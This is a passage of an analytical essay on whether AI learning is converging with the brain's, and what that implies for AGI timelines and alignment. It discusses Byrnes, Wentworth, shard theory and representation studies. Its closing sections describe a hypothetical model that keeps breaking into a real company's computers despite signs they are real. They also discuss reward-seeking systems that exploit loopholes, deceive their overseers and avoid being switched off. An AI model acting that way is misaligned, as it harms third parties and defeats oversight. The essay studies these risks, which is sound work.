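Steven Byrnes starts from nearly the same picture of the brain as Cannell but reaches a very different forecast. He too regards the cortex as a fairly uniform learner that starts out knowing almost nothing. Humans have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to build the rest of the body, so he thinks the brain's learning algorithm must be fairly simple. But he doesn't think deep learning has found it. He sees the brain as proof that a better algorithm exists, and he calls AI that used it brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence).

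In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that discovering it would change AI abruptly. He guesses that training a brain-like AGI would take a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest language models of 2022, or about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that in about six days at the peak speed Cannell gives for them. Cannell's own figure of 10²⁵ operations would take them almost nine years. Byrnes thinks the new approach will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. He expects it to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within two years.

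Byrnes expects such a short gap because the two kinds of AI learn differently. A language model becomes useful early by imitating what people have written. A learner without that help has to reach human level before it can do anything a language model can't, so people will ignore it until then. He argues that by that point, little prevents it from improving further. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled person and very little more to go far beyond it.

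In an interview in February 2026, Byrnes held to this view but accepted that language models had become more capable than he would have guessed. He no longer says they will plateau, since they may keep improving at many things, as chess programs do. But he thinks they will never keep building new ideas on top of other new ideas. He imagines millions of language models in a sealed box for thousands of years, with no new training data. People in a similar position invented language, science and the world economy. He thinks the models would not, because their discoveries would accumulate in the context window while their weights stayed the same.

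Byrnes also doubts that reinforcement learning has changed language models much. He cites a study in which a model trained this way usually found answers on its first try that the original model could find within 1,000 tries. Picking one attempt out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But ten bits per step can determine whether a model can complete a long project. A model that gets each step right once in 1,000 tries will complete a 20-step project once in 10⁶⁰ attempts, while a model that gets each step right on its first try will always complete it.

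The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks AI may be missing something like the brain's learning goals. In a 2016 paper with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, he proposed that different brain areas learn from different error measures, which change as a child develops, whereas engineers usually give a network one simple measure. He returned to the idea in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel at the end of 2025. If he is right, language models may need better training goals more than a new learning algorithm. Finding them could be quick if a few are enough, or slow if evolution needed thousands.

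One commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that a simple idea can still take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but engineers took years to get from that core to today's systems. The commenter adds that researchers could combine a new approach with language models, which would make the change more gradual. Byrnes replies to the first point that neuroscientists have already published 100,000 papers of useful detail, which researchers will be able to fit together once someone has the outline. The second point is harder to answer, because a company that found a better learning algorithm would have good reason to initialize it with knowledge from its language models.

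### A new paradigm could come soon

People who think language models will fall short often conclude that general AI is a long way off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander argues that this doesn't follow. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough came a years ago, the chance of waiting more than t years for the next is

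a / (a + t).

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote, so there is an even chance of something equally important within nine more years. The chance of nothing that important within three years is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that something will appear. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within a little over five years. He adds that a new approach would mature quickly, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and companies have already built the data centres.

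Alexander relies only modestly on convergence. He expects general AI to run on neural networks because the brain is one, which narrows the search but doesn't determine when general AI will arrive. His calculation also assumes that the next big idea will be enough. If it had only an even chance of being enough, the 25% would fall to about 13%.

Alexander and Byrnes disagree less about dates than it may seem. For an advance as big as the transformer, the formula gives a 36% chance within 5 years and a 74% chance within 25. They disagree about what happens after that advance. Alexander thinks companies will turn to a new approach only when language models stop improving, and that progress will then continue at about the same rate. If he is right, extending the current trend gives a good forecast even if language models are a dead end, but if Byrnes is right, it gives almost no warning.

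### What the results reveal directly

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a bridge can carry a ten-tonne lorry. Its likeness to other sound bridges is useful evidence until someone drives a ten-tonne lorry across it. Statisticians say that the test then screens off the likeness. If G is general AI by some date, A is what AI systems can already do and R is their resemblance to brains, A screens off R when

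P(G | A, R) = P(G | A).

The resemblance may have been a good reason to expect those abilities, but once we have seen them, we can't count it again.

Direct evidence of AI capabilities from 2026 leaves convergence with much less to add to forecasts. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. By February the figure was around 14 hours, though METR was running short of tasks hard enough to measure it well. In July the programmer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he had used Claude to translate about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days.

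An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture in May, and in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In 2025, Byrnes had used the hypothesis as an example of a problem that could stay unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, much as the brain's algorithm has stayed undiscovered. He expected language models to help find the next approach only as ordinary research tools do. The comparison now counts against that view, because an AI system that can supply the missing idea in a famous proof might also supply one in machine learning.

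These results don't refute his narrower claim. He had already allowed that a language model might come up with a new mathematical concept when existing knowledge had brought it within reach. But he doubts that it could then spend months building on that concept, and a single proof doesn't test this.

Forecasters can also extend such results without referring to the brain. If METR's figure doubled every five months, it would grow from 14 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about three years, by early 2029. Trends like this can break, but they have a decent record over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, in research engineering and mathematics, and fairly close on two more. On a cybersecurity benchmark it was 20 percentage points too low, partly because some forecasters had not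 extended the existing trend, a mistake that a brain score would not have corrected.

### Where architecture could still matter

Once a test has measured an ability in an AI system, the system's similarity to the brain adds no further evidence about that ability. But general AI also requires abilities that nobody has yet tested well, and for those, similarity to the brain may still be useful evidence.

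Continual learning is the clearest example. People keep improving at a job for years, so some algorithm can do it, but no one has shown that the algorithms in AI systems can. One proposal is to let a million copies of a model work for a week each and then train its successor on what they learned. Human knowledge also grows from one generation to the next, so no single system would have to learn forever. Byrnes expects mistakes to enter the training data and accumulate, until each generation of models is worse than the last.

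The choice of training data matters because a model learns nothing from an unlimited sample of its own writing, which it already predicts as well as possible. If it favours its likelier words when it writes, training on the result makes it more confident but no more accurate. Suppose it gives one word a 60% chance and another 40%, and the program that picks its words squares these chances and rescales them to add up to 100%. The first word then appears 69% of the time. After two more rounds of training on the output and squaring the new chances, it appears 96% of the time. Something outside the model has to pick out the good work. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, but it may take years to find out whether a decision about running a company was good. A lack of brain-like learning should therefore hold AI back more in running a company than in mathematics.

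Data efficiency raises a similar problem. Cannell estimates that by the age of 30 a person has heard, read or thought the equivalent of about 6 billion tokens. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, was trained on about a trillion, more than 150 times as many. In software, companies can make up for this by paying for specialised data. Kokotajlo sketches the best case that this won't work everywhere, though he isn't convinced by it. An AI system that learned slowly to lead an army or manage a corporation would make serious mistakes along the way, and the world might change before it had enough experience. He replies that in 1895 someone could have made an equally good case that aeroplanes would need a bird's energy efficiency. The gap in data efficiency is a reason to expect AI to reach some kinds of work later than others, but only a weak reason to expect a long delay overall.

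Similarity to the brain may be most informative about sudden changes of pace, because extrapolating a trend can't predict when it will break. If the brain uses a far more efficient algorithm that nobody has found, someone could find it at any time. Evidence that AI already learns the way the brain does would make such a discovery less likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that such an algorithm exists and, if it does, a 5% chance each year that someone finds it. The chance of a sudden jump within ten years is then about 8%. Strong evidence of convergence in learning algorithms might lower the 20% to 10%, which would lower the 8% to 4%.

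## Does convergence make AI easier to align?

Convergence probably makes AI alignment a little easier, but it mainly helps with the easier part of the problem. The optimistic argument is that an AI system forms concepts like ours, people find those concepts inside it, and training makes it act on the ones they choose. The evidence of convergence bears mostly on the first step. The third is harder, and a closer resemblance to the brain might even make it more difficult.

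### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives the best-known reason to expect shared concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis, which he explained in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, starts from how little of what happens inside an object affects anything far away. A box of gas contains a vast number of molecules, each with its own position and speed. Collisions soon scramble these details, and all that remains useful for predicting anything outside the box is the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. If D is the details, S the summary and F something far away, then

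P(F | D, S) = P(F | S).

Anyone who knows the summary learns nothing more about F from the details. Wentworth thinks everyday concepts such as "tree" are summaries of this kind. The concept leaves out the positions of individual cells and keeps what matters to someone across the field.

His telephone theorem explains why so little information survives a long chain of causes. If each step preserves 90% of some piece of information, less than 1% is left after 50 steps. Over a long enough chain, only information that every step passes on perfectly survives.

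The hypothesis combines three claims: that the physical world allows such short summaries, that human concepts are those summaries, and that many kinds of learner will find them. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results, including the telephone theorem, but criticised the project's progress, its methods and its relevance to AI alignment. The theorem describes what information is available at a distance, but experiments are needed to find out whether a network will organise itself around that information.

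The experiments so far support the hypothesis for edges and textures, and to some extent for groups of similar objects. AI alignment depends on concepts like harm, consent and honesty, which nobody has tested in this way. Language models can discuss all three, but they learned them from people, so their agreement with us is poor evidence of convergence. Concepts learned from people may still be as useful for alignment as independently discovered ones, provided that they work in new situations. Natural abstractions would matter more for future systems that learn mainly from their own experience.

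In an earlier post, *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that networks trained to predict the world will represent human values in some simple way. He argued that values are part of the natural summary of a human, much as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. The 2021 post claims, more cautiously, that the things people care about are natural abstractions. If so, a system could have our concepts of friends, forests and pain without any simple representation of how much each matters to us.

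### Does the same shape mean the same concept?

Suppose a network has a unit that responds to dogs, and it also responds to a horse in bad light. If the unit means "dog", the network has made a mistake, but if it means "dog, or horse in bad light", it hasn't. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026) use it against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They argue that a similarity score can show that two systems arrange their inputs alike, but not what either arrangement is about.

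Two systems can score as very similar and still differ in ways that matter in practice. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures, of which 500 show animals and five show empty cages. One system has a unit that responds only to animals, and another has a unit that responds to both animals and cages. The two units' responses have a correlation of 0.99 and a CKA of 0.98, even though the second unit gives the wrong response to every empty cage.

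Something close to this happened in VGG-16, an older image network. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They simulated the network's choices by pairing the two images that produced the most similar activity, which left the third as the odd one out. They then worked out which dimensions, such as "round" or "food-related", best explained each set of choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network.

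The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55 overall, and the best-matched dimensions at 0.80. But the network's "animal" dimension had very low values for some pictures of animals and high values for cages, mesh and various natural objects. Its "string" dimension included other thin, curvy things. People's dimensions mostly concerned what objects are, while the network's depended more on how they look. CLIP, a network that learns from captions as well as pictures, showed the same bias less strongly, so more varied training may reduce the gap.

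One answer to Fodor is that a state's function determines what it represents. According to Ruth Millikan, evolution gives states their functions, which would make it hard to say that a language model's states represent anything. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning from success and failure can also give a state a function. On this view, researchers have to find out what the rest of the network does with a state. If a self-driving car brakes when its "animal" unit is active, and training corrected it whenever it braked for an empty cage, there is a good case that the unit means "animal".

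Landau and Keren are right that similarity scores can't settle what a representation means. But they mainly dispute the claim that networks are discovering the structure of reality, and AI alignment has a more modest requirement, that a system's concepts keep referring to the right things. Similar structure helps somewhat with that. When Marcos-Manchón and colleagues lined up different people's brain responses by their overall shape alone, they could usually tell which responses were to the same photograph. A rich enough pattern of relations may fit the world in only one way. But it can't distinguish "animal" from "animal or cage" if none of the pictures shows an empty cage. The test set also lacks the cases that worry alignment researchers most, in which a very capable system has options that nobody has considered.

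### Training networks on human judgements

Developers don't have to wait for convergence, because they can train a network to see similarities as people do. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, began with a large vision model and the same collection of odd-one-out judgements. They learned a linear map,

x′ = Wx + b,

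which turned the model's representation x of each object into a new one, x′, that better predicted people's choices. A penalty on W discouraged changes to which objects were close together. The adjusted model agreed with people 61.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and people's own inconsistency sets a ceiling of about 66.7%.

This model then acted as a teacher for other networks. It judged ten million sets of three photographs, and the other networks learned to reproduce its judgements, including its uncertainty. If S_ab is the similarity of images a and b, the probability that they are the closest pair is

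exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)].

For example, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A network trained to match these probabilities learns which pair is closest and how clear the choice is.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the networks on new human judgements at three levels. The table shows how often the networks made the same choice as most people.

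| Type of choice | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within a single category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were on choices between very different categories, where one network had barely beaten guessing. That network had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures, but after training it placed them near other animals. The trained networks matched the majority's choice more often than people matched one another, which is possible because a majority vote cancels out individual quirks. They were also more uncertain about choices that took people longer. On choices between very different categories, the correlation between uncertainty and response time rose from at most 0.18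 to about 0.5.

Human-like similarities also made the networks more useful. When the networks had only one labelled example of each category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs chosen because image networks misclassify them.

The scores before training count against the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least in its simplest form. Networks trained on huge numbers of photographs had not learned some of the broad distinctions that people find obvious. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also learns from text, did only about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better. But a linear map was enough to bring the teacher close to the human ceiling, so the network evidently already contained most of the necessary information and gave other features more weight than people do. If the same is true of more abstract concepts,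 correcting them may not take much human data.

That condition is far from certain. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that their method ignores context, that people and cultures may differ in how they see similarities, and that human judgements contain flaws that networks shouldn't copy. The method also changes only how networks represent things, and grouping lizards with other animals doesn't make a network more likely to treat animals well.

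### Finding the concept that matters

Wentworth found it encouraging that a concept like "tree" often corresponds to a single neuron in a network, or to one direction in the activity of a few neurons. If human values were as easy to locate, researchers could connect them directly to the system's goals. He doubts it will be that simple, because nobody knows what kind of thing to look for. Human values might be a score for each possible outcome, a set of rules or something else.

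Mahner and colleagues' work shows that even simple concepts can mislead. Before comparing VGG-16's dimensions with people's, they highlighted the parts of an image that influenced each dimension, generated new images that pushed it as high as possible, and altered colours, shapes and backgrounds. All three methods suggested that the dimensions largely matched their labels. Only the comparison with people revealed the cages and mesh. That comparison relied on 4.7 million human judgements, and researchers have no such set for a concept like honesty.

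Researchers may also find a concept that has little effect on what the system does. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one language model's activity whether its answer would be right, then applied it to other models. It was correct 66% of the time, so the models shared some information about correctness. But when the researchers deleted that information, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed. On Shea's account, this information would hardly count as a representation of correctness, because the models made so little use of it.

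The experiment is less damaging than it sounds. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so there was little shared information to delete, and the models may have held copies of it elsewhere. Still, it illustrates why researchers should change a concept and check the effect before relying on it. Usama and Chang also found that, except in mathematics, models' representations were slightly more alike on problems most models got wrong than on problems most got right (CKA of 0.897 versus 0.830). Similar representations are therefore not a sign that the models have understood the problem.

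### From understanding to motive

Even a system with an accurate concept of human values has to be trained to act on it. Wentworth hopes that training will use the concept a network already has, because that is easier than building something new. But training data only approximate what people want. Suppose human raters approve the wrong answer in 2% of cases. If their mistakes are random, a model that does what people want will fit 98% of the ratings, and a model that predicts the raters can do no better. Training may then use the existing concept. But if the raters always approve the same confident-sounding falsehoods, a model that predicts the raters can fit 100% of the ratings, and training will favour it.

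Wentworth gives training a 10–20% chance of succeeding in this way if the network has a simple representation of human values. He gives that condition a 70% chance, which implies 7–14% for the whole path, and he puts it at about 10%. He thinks the most likely failure is a kind of deception that nobody intended, in which developers keep whichever systems appear to work and so select for appearances.

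Steven Byrnes argues that making AI more like the brain could make this step harder. In *Two subsystems*, part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and learns from scratch. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of innate circuits, some of which supply the rewards that direct learning. A person's cortex and a squirrel's may run similar algorithms, but the brainstem might reward high social status in the person and burying nuts in the squirrel. Marblestone, in Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, calls this account a "remarkable synthesis".

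Byrnes sorts the possible innate drives into three groups:

- Drives that intelligence may require, such as curiosity and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and speech.
- Other human drives, including sympathy, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger and fear of spiders.
- Drives that no animal has, such as increasing the balance of a particular bank account.

He expects developers to copy the brain's learning subsystem and add curiosity, because a capable system needs both. It doesn't need sympathy or guilt, and nobody understands how the brain produces them well enough to replicate them. He expects developers to reward the system for whatever they want done instead. For example, a system rewarded for a growing bank balance would do useful work until it became capable enough to hack the bank.

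His best evidence is that some people have general intelligence without the usual social motives. High-functioning sociopaths can make elaborate plans and correctly answer questions about what is honourable or just, but honour and justice don't motivate them. They grew up among other people and share our concepts. If that doesn't guarantee the usual social motives in a human brain, it is unlikely to do so in an AI system.

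In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), on artificial superintelligence (ASI), Byrnes says he thinks today's language models are mostly not ruthless because they owe their abilities almost entirely to imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless. An AI system that searches for the actions that best achieve an objective will tend to find loopholes, so a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught. Brains learn from the consequences of their actions, and he argues that they can't learn by imitation the way language models do, because predicting another person's words is a different operation from moving one's own mouth. If he is right, language models are safer partly because they learn differently from brains, and convergence in learning would remove that protection.

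One commenter replied that language models might keep the human-like goals they acquired by imitation even when developers train them further on results. Byrnes answered that the influence of imitation would fade as a system kept learning, until only what had worked shaped the system. Current models combine both kinds of training, so developers may be able to measure how quickly that influence fades.

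### What the human case shows

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who proposed shard theory in 2022, draw a more hopeful lesson from much the same picture of the brain. They too assume that the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch and that innate rewards are crude. On their account, a reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. A baby who drinks juice gets a reward from the sugar and is more likely to reach for juice the next time it is in view. Many such episodes leave a person with a collection of values, or shards, each active in certain situations.

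If this is right, people end up caring about juice, friends and fairness rather than reward itself. Most people who hear that a drug produces intense pleasure don't rearrange their lives to get it. This directly challenges the idea that a system trained on rewards will ruthlessly maximise them.

Shard theorists also point out that the genome can't contain instructions to value a learned concept such as "my friend's happiness", because it can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. Byrnes argues that, for the same reason, a mouse's innate reaction to a bird overhead can't depend on its visual cortex, so the brainstem has its own cruder detector. Yet most people come to care about their friends, so crude signals must be able to attach motives to learned concepts, at least in human brains. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Pope add that developers have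 far more control over a network than evolution had over a child, because they can choose all its training data and adjust every weight.

Both sides agree that people learn their values, but they disagree about how much the result depends on the particular rewards that humans are born with. Sociopaths are evidence for Byrnes, because an ordinary upbringing evidently isn't enough without the usual drives. The wide differences between cultures are evidence for the shard theorists, because they show how much experience can change what people value. Neither observation shows whether the rewards that AI companies use are closer to ordinary human drives or to a sociopath's. People also judge how well their values turned out by those same values, so their judgment is biased in favor of the result. The human case is good evidence that crude rewards can produce decent motives, but only weak evidence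 that they usually will.

### Knowing the rules and breaking them

Suppose a company tests whether a language model can break into computer systems. It tells the model that everything is a simulation, but someone has accidentally left the test connected to the internet. The model finds signs that its targets are real but still breaks into another company's system.

Language models learn from human writing that includes many discussions of why people shouldn't break into other people's computers. If even one model broke into a computer against its developers' intentions, that would show that exposure to human norms does not guarantee that a model will act as intended.

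Such a case would not show that the model had hostile goals, because the test required it to break into systems. A person who also believed the systems weren't real might have started the same way. The worrying part would be that the model continued despite signs that they were real. Byrnes would expect this from training that rewards finished tasks, but the model could also have misjudged what was real, which would be a failure of understanding more than of motive. One case also would not show how often models behave this way, since that depends on how many tests ran without trouble.

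### Which convergence would matter most

By Wentworth's figures, shared concepts achieve little by themselves. If there is a 70% chance that AI systems will represent human values simply, and a 15% chance (the middle of his 10–20% range) that training then makes use of that representation, the chance of alignment by default is about 10%. Certainty about the first step would raise the total only to 15%, whereas raising the chance of the second to 50% would bring it to 35%. Convergence in concepts should therefore lower estimates of how hard alignment is, but only slightly. It should lower them more if researchers find that systems converge on concepts such as harm and consent without having learned them from people.

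Convergence in learning is more likely to raise estimates of misalignment risk. If AI systems learned as brains do, from the consequences of their own actions, they would depend less on imitating people, which seems to account for much of their good behaviour today. Shard theorists could reply that humans would then be a better guide to AI. That would be somewhat reassuring, but only if developers also find rewards that work as well as the ones people are born with.

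Convergence in motives would change the estimates most, and the direction depends on the motive. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so AI systems might end up resembling people in these ways without anyone intending it, which would make alignment harder. Sympathy and guilt probably evolved because our ancestors depended on one another, and training a system to complete tasks puts no similar pressure on it. If a network developed something like sympathy without learning it from human examples, that would be stronger evidence that alignment is easier than any brain score would be.
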